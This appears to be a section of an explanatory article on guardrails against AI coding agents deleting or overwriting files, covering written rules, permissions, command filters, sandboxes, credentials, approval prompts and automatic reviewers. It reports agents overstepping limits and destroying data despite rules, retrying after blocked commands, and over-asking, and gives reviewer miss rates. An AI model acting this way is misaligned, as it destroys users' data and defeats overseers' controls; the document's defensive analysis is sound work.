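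Jia and colleagues also varied the instructions in their test. One version told each agent that the company trusted it to work independently within normal operations. The other described actions outside normal operations as "rare and strictly prohibited" and told the agent to watch for risks in its actions. The warning lowered the rate of unsafe behaviour in most of the five broad risk categories they studied.

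No version left both texts out, so the expression of trust may have caused part of the difference by making agents bolder. If so, writing "work on your own and don't bother me" in an instruction file could have the same effect. OpenAI similarly observed that prompts urging persistence made GPT-5.6 overreach more. Written instructions can raise or lower the risk, and a user may have both kinds in the same file.

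### When an agent reads the rule and breaks it

In the UK AI Security Institute's exercises, Astra's reasoning mentioned the permitted scope in every run of a group that was especially likely to go wrong, yet Astra often went outside it. A stronger reminder to consider the limits would presumably have done little in those runs, since its reasoning already mentioned them.

OpenAI also measured what models do after a command is blocked. Codex can have a second model review risky commands. When the reviewer blocks one, the agent receives a message that explains the decision and tells it not to try anything similar. Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of test runs, mostly by repeating nearly the same command, while Astra did not try in any run.

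Both models did worse with less explicit barriers, such as an access-denied error. At their highest reasoning setting, Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI notes that the stakes in this test were mostly low.

An agent may also break a general warning without noticing. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's findings on its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports that someone asked the model to stop one evaluation and it stopped everyone's, despite specific warnings to be careful. The model may well have thought it was being careful. A warning to be careful doesn't identify which processes belong to whom, so it can't correct a model's mistaken picture of the system.

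Rules can also disappear from the prompt, as the instruction did in the case of Summer Yue's inbox. A rule works only if it is still in the prompt and the model follows it. If the rule is there 95% of the time when it matters, and the model follows it 95% of the time when it is there, the rule works in about 90% of cases. Training a model to be more obedient raises only the second figure, while a harness that puts the rule back after each compaction raises the first.

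### Is a rule that sometimes fails worth writing?

Written rules prevented a large share of the errors in the controlled tests, which are better evidence of how often rules fail than incident reports are. The agents in the Replit and PocketOS cases had explicit rules and destroyed the data anyway, but nobody files a report when a rule works, so such reports can't show the failure rate.

Rules are also easy to add. Someone can write one in a minute, without administrator rights or any knowledge of how the harness works, and it can cover situations that no filter recognises. The main drawback is that a cautious agent gets less done on its own. OpenAI says it wanted GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting data "without relying on extra cautious prompting" while becoming more autonomous, which suggests that the prompting had been limiting autonomy. OpenAI also tests whether its models ask permission when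 the task is already clear, which it treats as a way of avoiding work.

How much a rule helps depends a great deal on what it says. Suppose an agent in the example folder follows its rules perfectly:

- "Be careful when deleting files" settles nothing, because the agent still has to guess which files matter.
- "Never delete `.env`" saves the passwords. It does nothing for `session.db` or `report.bak`, and the user must have thought of the file in advance.
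- "Never delete a file that a running program has open" saves the database, if the program is running at the time.
- "Delete only what a program can rebuild, and list everything else for me" leaves the agent with `build/cache/`. It saves all four files the user wants, at the price of leaving the old upload where it is.

The last rule works best because the user doesn't need to foresee what is in the folder. It allows the agent to delete only files that a program can rebuild, so a file nobody thought of is safe by default. It would also suit a model that treats everything as allowed unless it is clearly prohibited, since the rule prohibits deleting anything else. The agent still has to know which files a program can rebuild, and it could be wrong.

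A written rule can do harm if it makes the user less cautious. Suppose a good rule cuts the chance of a wrongful deletion from 1% to 0.2% per task. If the user then feels safe enough to let the agent work on data worth ten times as much, the expected loss per task doubles. At Replit, only a written freeze protected the live database.

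## What can permissions, command filters and sandboxes stop?

The freeze at Replit existed only as text, so nothing stopped the agent once it chose to act. Software outside the model can refuse an action before or while it runs. The harness can check a request to one of its built-in tools, or compare the text of a shell command with a list of patterns. Once a command is running, the operating system can refuse it access to a file.

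### Permissions on built-in tools

Before a built-in tool runs, the harness checks the path in the request against the user's rules. In Claude Code, adding `Edit(.env)` to the deny list blocks edits to any file called `.env` in the project. Anthropic says deny rules are always checked first, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. The rules also follow links, so if a link called `notes` leads to `.env`, an edit to `notes` fails too.

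The user has to write these rules exactly. Claude Code accepts `Write(.env)`, but the rule has no effect because Claude Code checks file changes against `Edit` rules. A path in a rule must begin with two slashes to start at the top of the file system, whereas a shell needs only one. Either mistake leaves the files unprotected, so it is worth testing a rule by asking the agent to edit a harmless file that the rule covers and checking that the edit fails.

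The shell is the larger gap. Claude Code applies its file rules to some shell commands it recognises, such as `cat` and `sed`, but not to a script that opens files itself. Zhong and colleagues found 77 reports in which an agent could use the shell to get round a policy on built-in tools. In some, the harness had blocked its own deletion tool and the agent used `rm` instead.

Agents mostly delete files through the shell, so permissions on built-in tools do little to prevent deletion. These permissions help more against overwriting, which was slightly more common than deletion among the incidents and exploits in the study. In the example folder, the `.env` rule stops an agent from emptying the file with the edit tool, but not from deleting it with `git clean -xfd`.

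### Command filters

Most harnesses come with default patterns for filtering shell commands. Zhong and colleagues counted about 150 default rules in Claude Code, 122 in Copilot, 120 in Codex, 75 in Gemini CLI and none in Cursor. Copilot's rules take up 5,600 lines of code, partly because shell commands are hard to parse. One line can join several commands or wrap one command inside another. Claude Code splits such lines and checks each part, so a rule against `rm` still works when `rm` follows another command. Even so, Anthropic says such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program".

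The harm a command does depends on its effect on the files, which can't be reliably predicted from its text. Many programs can delete a file, and so can any script, so no list of patterns covers them all. The same text can also have very different effects. `rm -r tmp` removes rubbish in most projects, but in the example folder it also removes a live database. `rm -rf "$HOME"` deletes either an empty test folder or everything the user owns, depending on the value of `HOME`, which may not be available to the filter.

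These varying effects are probably the bigger problem for accidents. An agent that has misjudged the example folder will usually write a plain `rm -r tmp`. A filter can either allow the command, which deletes the database along with the rubbish, or refuse it, which leaves both in place.

Filters work better when the text of a command is enough to show the danger. Claude Code checks for `rm` and `rmdir` commands aimed at what Anthropic calls critical paths, including the top of the file system, the home folder, a whole Windows drive and the folder the agent is working in. Permissions the user saved in advance can't approve these commands. The check covers the stray `~/` that wiped a home folder in December 2025. It also catches `rm -rf "$scratch"/*`, which would delete almost everything if the variable were empty. The version with `"${scratch:?}"/*` passes the check because the shell stops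 with an error if the variable has no value. Anthropic warns that the check can miss some commands and that other programs can delete the same folders.

Claude Code's automatic risk classifier is a language model, so it can do more than match patterns. Its default block list includes irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, discarding uncommitted work with `git restore .`, and clearing a shared temporary folder by wildcard or age instead of by file name. These three cover many of the mistakes described so far.

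The classifier has less information than the agent. When Claude Code sends it a command to review, the request includes the user's messages and the agent's earlier actions, but not the results of those actions. Anthropic removes the results so that hostile text in a file can't influence the decision. So a classifier reviewing `rm -r tmp build/cache` doesn't receive the listing that shows `session.db`. Claude Code partly makes up for this by running `git status` before commands that could discard work and including in the request whether there are any changed or untracked files.

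The classifier doesn't review most edits made with the built-in tools inside the project. If an agent emptied `report.bak` with the edit tool, the classifier would not review the edit, even though the contents would be lost just as if the agent had deleted the file.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox enforces its limits while the command runs. By then the shell has replaced `~` and `$HOME` with real paths, and the operating system checks each attempt to write or delete against those limits, so the wording of the command makes no difference. The limits also apply to any program the command starts, so a script can't delete anything that a plain `rm` couldn't.

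Codex runs commands in a sandbox by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, these commands can change files only in the workspace (the current folder and temporary folders such as `/tmp`) and have no network access. If a task needs more access, Codex asks the user. In a folder without version control, Codex recommends starting with read-only access.

Some commands can't work under these limits, such as an installer that needs to write to a shared folder. OpenAI says that when the model can't run a command in the sandbox, the user can approve running it outside with full access. A user who approves the installer because it needs one folder therefore also lets it change every other file they own.

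With the sandbox in place, `rm -rf ~/` fails on nearly everything in the home folder. But `rm` carries on after an error, so if the project is inside the home folder, as it often is, the command would eventually reach it and have permission to delete the files there. If the user starts the agent in the home folder itself, that whole folder is the workspace and the sandbox protects almost none of it.

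Codex keeps a few things inside the workspace read-only, including Git's history in `.git`. If a command emptied the example folder, the committed version of `settings.tmp.yaml` would therefore still be recoverable. But an ordinary commit must write to `.git`, so it needs permission to run outside the sandbox.

Claude Code has a similar sandbox, but Anthropic leaves it off by default and offers it on Windows only within WSL2, a Linux environment. The sandbox covers only shell commands. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the user has told it to refuse. Codex on macOS is stricter and, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*, won't run a command if the sandbox can't enforce the chosen limits.

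An old permission can also let a command run outside the sandbox without anyone noticing. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. If the user once allowed Claude to run that command without asking, the same rule approves the retry. The strict sandbox mode setting turns these retries off.

Turning on the sandbox can even make the project folder less safe. In auto-allow mode, Claude Code runs most sandboxed commands without asking, including deletions inside the project that it would otherwise have asked about. That suits someone worried about their home folder, but it leaves project files such as `report.bak` less protected.

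### What the main agents do by default

The table compares what five agents do by default. The entries for Claude Code and Codex are based on their makers' documentation (as of June 2026 for Codex) and assume a project under version control. The other three come from Zhong and colleagues.

| Agent | Edits inside the project with built-in tools | Edits outside the project with built-in tools | Sandbox for shell commands |
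|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Allows most | Has a classifier review them | Off |
| Codex | Allows | Asks | On, with the option to run outside |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Refuses | Off |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | On, with the option to run outside |
| Copilot in VS Code | Asks | Refuses | Off |

None of the five agents both asks before editing project files and confines shell commands. Codex and Cursor confine shell commands but edit project files freely. Gemini CLI and Copilot ask before editing but leave the sandbox off. A user who switches from one agent to another may lose a protection they relied on.

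These defaults change quickly. Zhong and colleagues say that Claude Code asks before writing to the project, which was true until Anthropic made automatic review the usual starting mode.

### The example folder behind each guardrail

Suppose the user tries the guardrails one at a time: a rule that stops the agent's built-in tools from editing `.env` and `settings.tmp.yaml`, a filter that blocks every `rm` command, and a sandbox that allows changes only in the project folder, which is inside the user's home folder.

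| Action by the agent | Rule on built-in tools | Filter against `rm` | Workspace sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rm -r tmp build/cache` | Runs, database lost | Refused, rubbish stays | Runs, database lost |
| `git clean -xfd` | Runs, three wanted files lost | Runs, three wanted files lost | Runs, three wanted files lost |
| Emptying `settings.tmp.yaml` with the edit tool | Refused | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
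| `rm -rf ~/` | Runs, home folder lost | Refused | Fails outside the project, but can empty the project |

Of the three, only the sandbox limits a mistake regardless of which command caused it. It would have saved Davidov's photographs if the agent had been working in another folder. But it doesn't protect `settings.tmp.yaml` or `.env`, because both are inside the workspace, and the operating system has no basis for treating them differently from the leftover upload next to them.

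### A policy that protects the settings

A path policy can add that distinction. The following lines use the permission profiles that OpenAI is testing in Codex:

```toml
default_permissions = "keep-settings"

[permissions.keep-settings]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.keep-settings.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"settings.tmp.yaml" = "read"
".env" = "read"
```

The profile starts from the usual workspace limits and makes two files read-only. OpenAI defines `read` as letting a command read a file but not create, change, rename or delete it. `rm`, `git clean` or a script that tried to delete these two files would fail. The stricter value `deny` also blocks reading. It would keep the agent from reading the passwords in `.env`, but a program that the agent starts for a test couldn't load them either.

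The policy also gets in the way of legitimate work:

- The agent can't add a new option to `settings.tmp.yaml`, even when the user asks for it.
- A setup script can't write a new password to `.env`.
- Git can't switch to a branch that has a different version of `settings.tmp.yaml`, because it would have to replace the file. Anthropic describes the same failure with files that its own sandbox protects.

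The two lines don't protect `session.db` or `report.bak`. The user could add both, but would first have to remember that they exist. Making the database read-only wouldn't disturb the program already using it, because that program runs outside the sandbox. But it would break a second copy of the program that the agent started for testing, if that copy needed to write to the database.

For a session that is only about tidying up, it is easier to list what the agent may change:

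```toml
default_permissions = "tidy"

[permissions.tidy]
extends = ":read-only"

[permissions.tidy.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"build/cache" = "write"
```

With this profile the agent can empty the cache and can't harm anything else in the folder, including files that nobody thought of. The result is almost the same as with the best of the written rules in the previous section, but it no longer depends on the model. The old upload and the cache folder itself both stay, since removing the folder would mean changing `build`. The profile would be useless for programming, so a user would keep it for clean-ups and use a less restrictive one for other work.

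Computer scientists call this approach least privilege, which means giving a program only the rights its task needs. It fails if the user approves running a command outside the sandbox, where the profile doesn't apply.

### Limits on cloud credentials

A sandbox on the user's computer doesn't control what happens on a remote server. At PocketOS, the local machine only sent a short request, and the deletion happened on Railway's servers. Blocking network access would have stopped the request. But if the user allows a connection to a cloud provider because the task needs it, a rule that filters only by address will allow a request to delete the database as well as a request for its status.

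The limit then has to be in the credential or at the provider. Several were missing at PocketOS:

| Limit | What it prevents | At PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| A credential for one kind of operation | A token for managing web addresses can't delete storage | Missing: the token also allowed deletions |
| A credential for one environment | Work on the test system can't affect the live one | Missing: the token worked on the live database |
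| Deletion protection | One mistaken request doesn't become final at once | Present in the web dashboard, missing for requests from programs |
| Separate accounts for testing and live data | Credentials for the test account are useless on live data | Not effective: the agent could read a token for the live system |

Either limit on the credential would alone have stopped the deletion. Deletion protection would have given Crane two days to cancel it. Separate accounts help only if the agent can't read the live credentials, which default settings often don't ensure. Anthropic says that sandboxed commands in Claude Code can by default read almost the whole computer, including files with credentials, and that Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block.

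The same reasoning applies to the agent at OpenAI that couldn't find virtual machines 1, 2 and 3 and acted on three others instead. If its credential had covered only the machines the user named, the provider would have refused those actions. Claude Code's classifier makes a similar check in the harness. By default, it blocks the deletion of a database or other stored resource that Claude didn't create in the session and the user didn't name.

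Deletion protection stops someone from removing a database, but usually not from emptying the tables inside it. The destructive tests in Lemos's case reportedly emptied the tables. A read-only login to the live database would prevent that. Tests that need to write data can use a separate database with its own login.

Narrow credentials take effort because somebody has to create one for each purpose and replace it when the task changes. Providers don't always make that easy, as Railway conceded about its own tokens. The extra half hour is clearly worthwhile for a system that holds a company's only customer records, but it may not be for a test database that a script can rebuild.

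### Do tight limits make people switch them off?

Users may turn off a guardrail that blocks too much. Zhong and colleagues count 41 reports of sandboxes that didn't fit the work. Some stopped test suites or builds from running, while others left files inside the boundary exposed. They argue that users eventually turn the sandbox off when a harness keeps offering to rerun failed commands without it. OpenAI's explanation of the July 2026 deletions is consistent with this, since most of them happened to users who had given the agent full access.

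Even the last check can annoy people. Claude Code still shows a prompt for critical paths in the mode that skips other prompts, but Anthropic has since added a setting, `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`, that removes this prompt too.

A looser limit can prevent more losses than a tight one if fewer users switch it off. Suppose a tight limit prevents 95% of losses while it is on, but 30% of users switch it off. A looser limit prevents 80%, and only 2% switch it off. If all users face the same risk, the tight limit prevents about 67% of total losses and the looser one about 78%. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have published real ones.

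The objection applies less to sandboxes than to constant approval requests. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox reduces interruptions because the agent can work freely inside it and asks only when it needs to leave. OpenAI follows the same principle in its own use of Codex, where low-risk everyday actions should go through without friction. Users who find a sandbox less tiresome than approving each command have a reason to keep it on.

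When a limit blocks necessary work, the user can often allow access to one more path instead of removing the limit. Anthropic recommends this for tools that need to write to a particular folder. According to the University of Vermont, an organisation's administrators can also set prohibitions in Claude Code's permission rules that users can't override, although users can still expand what the sandbox lets commands read.

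Ordinary sandboxes need the right limits before a command starts. The Linux tools behind them either fix the list of accessible files at that point or let a running program tighten its limits but never loosen them. If a command turns out to need one more folder, the harness has to stop it and run it again with access to that folder.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that removes this restriction. It sits between the agent and the real files, so a rule about a path applies to every program, and to built-in tools if the harness also runs them through YoloFS. When a command tries to open a file that needs the user's decision, YoloFS pauses that access and shows the user the path and whether the access is a read or a write. The user can allow it, or refuse it and make the refusal permanent, and the command then continues.

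In tests on 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without it, and needed fewer answers from the user. So a system can enforce path rules without making agents less useful, at least on tasks like these. In 8 of 11 other tasks, which had hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage. They could do this because YoloFS also keeps changes apart from the real files and can undo them, so these results don't show how many losses the path rules alone would prevent.

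## When should an agent ask before deleting, and does asking work?

A path rule can block an agent's access to `report.bak`, but only the user can decide whether anyone still needs the report. Questions take up the user's time, though, and people who get too many stop reading them. An agent should therefore find out as much as it can on its own before asking.

### What the agent can check first

A careful agent could handle a clean-up in six steps:

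1. Turn the request into a list of files with a dry run. `git clean -xdn`, for example, prints what `git clean -xfd` would delete. If Git tracks nothing in a folder, it prints only the folder's name, so in the example it would print `tmp/` and never mention `session.db`. The agent has to expand each folder into the files inside it.
2. Write out every path in full, replacing `~`, variables, wildcards and links with what they stand for. Anything that turns out to be outside the folder the user meant is off limits.
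3. Find out who created each item. The record of the session shows which files the agent made. The owner listed by the operating system doesn't help, because the agent and the user share an account.
4. Check whether a program uses or refers to the item. On macOS and Linux, `lsof` lists the files that running programs have open, and a text search finds file names mentioned in the project's code. Neither check can prove that a file is unused. The program may be closed for the night, or the code may assemble the file name from parts.
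5. Check whether a program can rebuild the item. Good evidence would be a build script that writes to that folder, or a cache tag.
6. Sort the items into three lists. An item is clear if it fits the request, nothing is using it, and either a program can rebuild it or the agent made it as scratch material in this session. It is protected if a program uses or refers to it, if it holds passwords, or if it is off limits. Everything else is doubtful.

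In the example folder, the checks settle four of the six items:

| Item | What the agent finds | List |
|---|---|---|
| `build/cache/` | The build script writes it, and no program has it open | Clear |
| `tmp/session.db` | A running program has it open | Protected |
| `settings.tmp.yaml` | The code reads it at startup | Protected |
| `.env` | It holds passwords | Protected |
| `tmp/upload-001.tmp` | No program has it open, but nothing can rebuild it | Doubtful |
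| `report.bak` | Nothing refers to it, and the original is missing | Doubtful |

The agent can now delete the cache and ask one question: "Shall I also delete `tmp/upload-001.tmp`, which looks like a leftover from an upload, and `report.bak`, which seems to be the only copy of a report?" It can add that it is keeping the other three files and why, in case the user disagrees. If the user says yes to the upload and no to the report, the agent will have deleted exactly the files the user intended, whereas the best written rule and the sandbox profile for tidying both left the old upload behind.

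The agent should then delete the approved files by their full paths rather than with a new pattern, after checking just beforehand that no program has started using them. Davidov approved deleting some Office files but apparently lost his photographs to a different command. An approval protects the user only if the deletion can't go beyond it. The harness can enforce this by comparing the files about to be deleted with the approved list.

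### When a question is worth the interruption

Whether to ask about a doubtful file depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance that the user wants the file, L the cost of losing it, B the benefit of removing it if it is rubbish, and q the cost of a question that gets a correct answer. Compared with a perfect decision, the agent's three options have these expected costs:

- Deleting the file costs pL, because the agent loses something valuable with probability p.
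- Leaving it costs (1 − p)B, because the rubbish stays with probability 1 − p.
- Asking costs q, because a correct answer leads to the right decision either way.

So asking beats deleting when pL exceeds q, and it beats leaving the file when (1 − p)B exceeds q.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the user wants the file, replacing it would take 500 minutes, deleting an unwanted file saves one minute, and asking takes half a minute. In the second column, the agent moves the file to the trash, so a mistake takes only two minutes to fix.

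| Option | Expected cost if L = 500 | Expected cost if L = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 5 minutes | 0.02 minutes |
| Leave | 0.99 minutes | 0.99 minutes |
| Ask | 0.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes |

The agent should ask before deleting a file permanently, even though the file is almost certainly unneeded. If the file goes to the trash, the agent should delete it without asking. With the other numbers unchanged, asking becomes the better option once a mistake would waste more than 50 minutes.

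Under the rule, some questions also aren't worth asking. If removing a small leftover file saves the user only six seconds, asking about it takes more of their time than leaving it. The agent can leave the file and mention it in its closing message.

If an agent asks a question in the middle of a task, the work may have to wait for the answer, which could take an hour if the user has gone to lunch. Clean-ups are rarely urgent, so the agent can finish everything else first and ask about deleting files at the end.

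No amount of time would replace 15 years of family photographs. For files like those, L is enormous and minutes are a poor measure of it, so the agent should never delete them on its own judgement.

### Two hundred files

Small risks add up over many files, just as they do over the steps of a long task. If a folder holds 200 files and each independently has a 1% chance of being wanted, there is a 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, chance that the user wants at least one. On average, the user would want two of them.

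With L at 500 minutes, deleting all 200 files would lose 1,000 minutes on average. Leaving them all would lose 198 minutes, and asking about each file separately would take 100. Asking once about the whole list might take about seven minutes, with half a minute for the interruption and two seconds for each name.

A question bothers the user mostly by interrupting them, so adding another file to the list bothers them little more. In the example, the agent has to ask about `report.bak` anyway. Including the old upload takes the user two more seconds, which is worthwhile even if the upload wouldn't have justified a separate question.

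Real files usually aren't independent. If one program wrote all 200, the user probably wants all of them or none. The chance that at least one is wanted may then be close to 1%, but a mistake destroys the whole set, so the expected loss is the same as for independent files. Their shared origin also makes the question simpler, because the agent can describe the group in one line, with its size, its age and a way to see the names.

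### Do agents notice when to ask?

An agent asks only if it notices that the request leaves something open. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this with 500 descriptions of real software problems that people had judged complete enough to solve. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote a vague version of each by removing much of the detail. The agents received either the full or the vague version, along with one of three prompts about asking. These ranged from permission to ask if anything was unclear to a statement that questions were critical to success.

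The table shows how often each model failed to ask about a vague description and how often it asked about a complete one. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Model | Mild prompt: vague, didn't ask | Mild prompt: complete, asked | Strong prompt: vague, didn't ask | Strong prompt: complete, asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
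| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

When the prompt didn't mention asking, the models almost never asked. Stronger encouragement helped Claude Sonnet 4, but with it Llama asked about nearly everything and DeepSeek asked less. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it solves programming problems about as well as Claude Sonnet 4. So a capable model doesn't necessarily detect missing information, and "ask if you're unsure" in an instruction file may have very different effects on different models.

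Vijayvargiya and colleagues also required the models to ask questions, with GPT-4o playing the user and answering only from the complete description. All six models solved more of the vague problems than they did without asking. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with complete descriptions, while Llama reached 54%.

The quality of the questions mattered too. Claude Sonnet 4 asked about four questions per problem and Qwen about six, but they got nearly the same amount of information. The two Sonnet models read the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. DeepSeek and Qwen asked straight away, even about details that were in the code, and some of DeepSeek's questions were so technical that the user was unlikely to know the answer.

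These results support checking before asking, but they come from older models working on programming problems, where a bad guess failed a test but destroyed nothing. The simulated user was also probably more cooperative than a real one. The comparison of vague and complete descriptions counted only questions in an agent's first three turns, so an agent that investigated for longer before asking would have appeared not to notice that a description was vague.

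Training can improve an agent's decision to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a trained agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions in a test set called IN3. It correctly decided whether to ask for about 84% of all the instructions, vague and complete. That is a good score for a conversation, but an agent that can delete files still needs another safeguard if it misses one vague request in seven.

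*Asking What Matters* (2026) examines which missing details affect success in software tasks and which questions users can answer, and uses the findings to train models. A question about a deletion should likewise affect the outcome and be one the user can answer. "Is `report.bak` temporary?" makes the user work out what the agent means by "temporary". "Do you still need this report? I can't find another copy" is easier to answer, and the answer determines whether the agent should delete the file.

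### What if the user says yes without looking?

The decision rule depends on the user answering correctly, but people who get too many requests start approving them without reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

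Even careful reviewers can have a high approval rate, because if 97% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of all commands. To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

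The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone with real files at risk. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing these prompts with its own automatic reviewer. Even so, the decline over a session is what fatigue would produce, and the artificial setting alone doesn't easily explain it.

Poor answers change the decision rule. Let c be the chance that the user spots a file they want when the agent asks about it. Asking then costs q + (1 − c)pL, ignoring cases in which the user refuses to delete rubbish. With the earlier figures for a permanent deletion:

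| Chance that the user spots a wanted file | Cost of asking | Best option |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 minutes | Ask |
| 13.6% | 4.8 minutes | Leave the file (0.99 minutes) |
| 5% | 5.25 minutes | Leave the file (0.99 minutes) |

If the user catches only 5% of mistakes, asking is even worse than deleting the file without asking, which loses the user 5 minutes. Asking is better than leaving the file only if the user would catch more than about 90% of mistakes. Nobody has shown that people spot a wanted file in a list as rarely as the testers spotted a dangerous command, so the lower rows are only an illustration. But an agent that has already asked 50 questions today should probably keep any file it is unsure about.

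Many users turn off some or all permission prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips them. By June 2026, about half of its terminal users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover every Python or Node program, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything.

OpenAI has the same problem with its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of them let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. One person had permanently approved a command that starts a second Codex with its protections off.

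### Prompts that show a command instead of its effects

Some users read the prompt and still can't tell what they are approving. Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt showed a script that checked whether the file existed, edited it and searched it afterwards. It could have shown the effect in one line, with the file's name, the old word and the new one. The prompt also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`. Accepting would have let Codex edit any file with that command without asking again.

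A short command can be just as hard to judge. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, which clears out old build results and rebuilds the project. What it deletes depends on each project's Makefile, the file that defines these steps, so the user sees the same prompt whether the command removes only the `build` folder or also the source code and Git's history.

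For the example folder, the prompt "This will delete `session.db`, which a running program is using" gives the user a reason to hesitate, while "Allow `rm -r tmp build/cache`?" does not. People seem willing to object when a request gives them something to judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. The gap suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't show that plans help them spot danger, because users often reject a plan just because they want a different approach.

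Wu and colleagues built Caper, which judges an agent's commands by their effects. It saves a snapshot of an isolated workspace, runs the command there and records what changed. A language model then compares the changes with the user's request. If the model approves the changes, Caper keeps them. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

The test of Caper used 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool deleted or overwrote a file it shouldn't have touched. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Caper blocked the command in 84.3% of the harmful tasks and only 1.0% of the twins. Without the record of observed effects, the same model blocked 61.8% of the twins. It blocked the same share when asked to predict the effects from the files involved, though predicting them prevented slightly more harm than observing them.

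Caper typically took 3.2 seconds for each decision, plus about half a second to run the command in isolation. It can't undo anything that leaves the workspace, such as a request to a cloud provider. In the example folder, it would detect that `session.db` had disappeared, but not that a program outside the isolated copy still had it open, so the agent would still need to check that itself.

### Automatic reviewers

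Claude Code's risk classifier is part of a feature called auto mode, and Codex has a similar reviewer called Auto-review. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published figures on how often their reviewer allows harmful actions and how often it blocks harmless ones.

Auto mode's reviewer works in two stages. A quick filter flags suspicious actions, erring on the side of blocking, and the model then reasons more carefully about the flagged ones. Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to go beyond what a user authorised.

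| Version | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous. Out of 10,000 actions, the full reviewer would block about eight of the ten dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones, so most of its blocks would be mistakes. A mistaken block is a fairly minor disruption, since Claude is told the reason and usually finds another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

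In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't agreed to a command that overwrites the shared history. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the reviewer may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous. So the ambiguity of a request like "delete the temporary files" makes it hard for the reviewer as well as the agent.

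Anthropic instructs the reviewer to read permission narrowly. In one case, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work in Git. The agent selected branches on the shared server by pattern and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode is meant to block this, because the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. It is also meant to block an agent that is told "cancel my job" and picks the job with the most similar name.

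In Anthropic's study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The session data is weaker evidence than the study, because people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work and because another model graded the harm.

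The results were much worse in an outside test, where the danger wasn't visible in the command. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode on their tasks with hidden harm, using a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the tasks, compared with 71.6% when the agent ran in a different harness with no reviewer. When Caper replaced the built-in reviewer, with the same two models, harm occurred in 6.9%. The test is weak evidence about auto mode with Anthropic's own models, but it shows how much a reviewer misses when it has no information about a command's effects.

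According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex's reviewer considers only requests that would otherwise need the user's approval, mostly to go beyond the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, so nobody reviewed them.
- 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713.
- Of the seven it refused, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

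With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests. The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved themselves. The 0.9% it refused look like false alarms, but people approve requests readily, so some of those refusals may have been correct.

The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach, a figure that can't be compared directly with auto mode's 83% on real cases. OpenAI also tested the reviewer on actions planted by attackers. It caught 99.3% of attempts to run hostile code or send data out, but only 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the missed cases weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed.

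For the example folder, the main gap is that Codex can run `rm -r tmp build/cache` without Auto-review checking it, because all six items are in the workspace. The reviewer might well notice the database if it were consulted, since it receives the results of earlier commands and can look at files itself.

### Should an agent always confirm a deletion?

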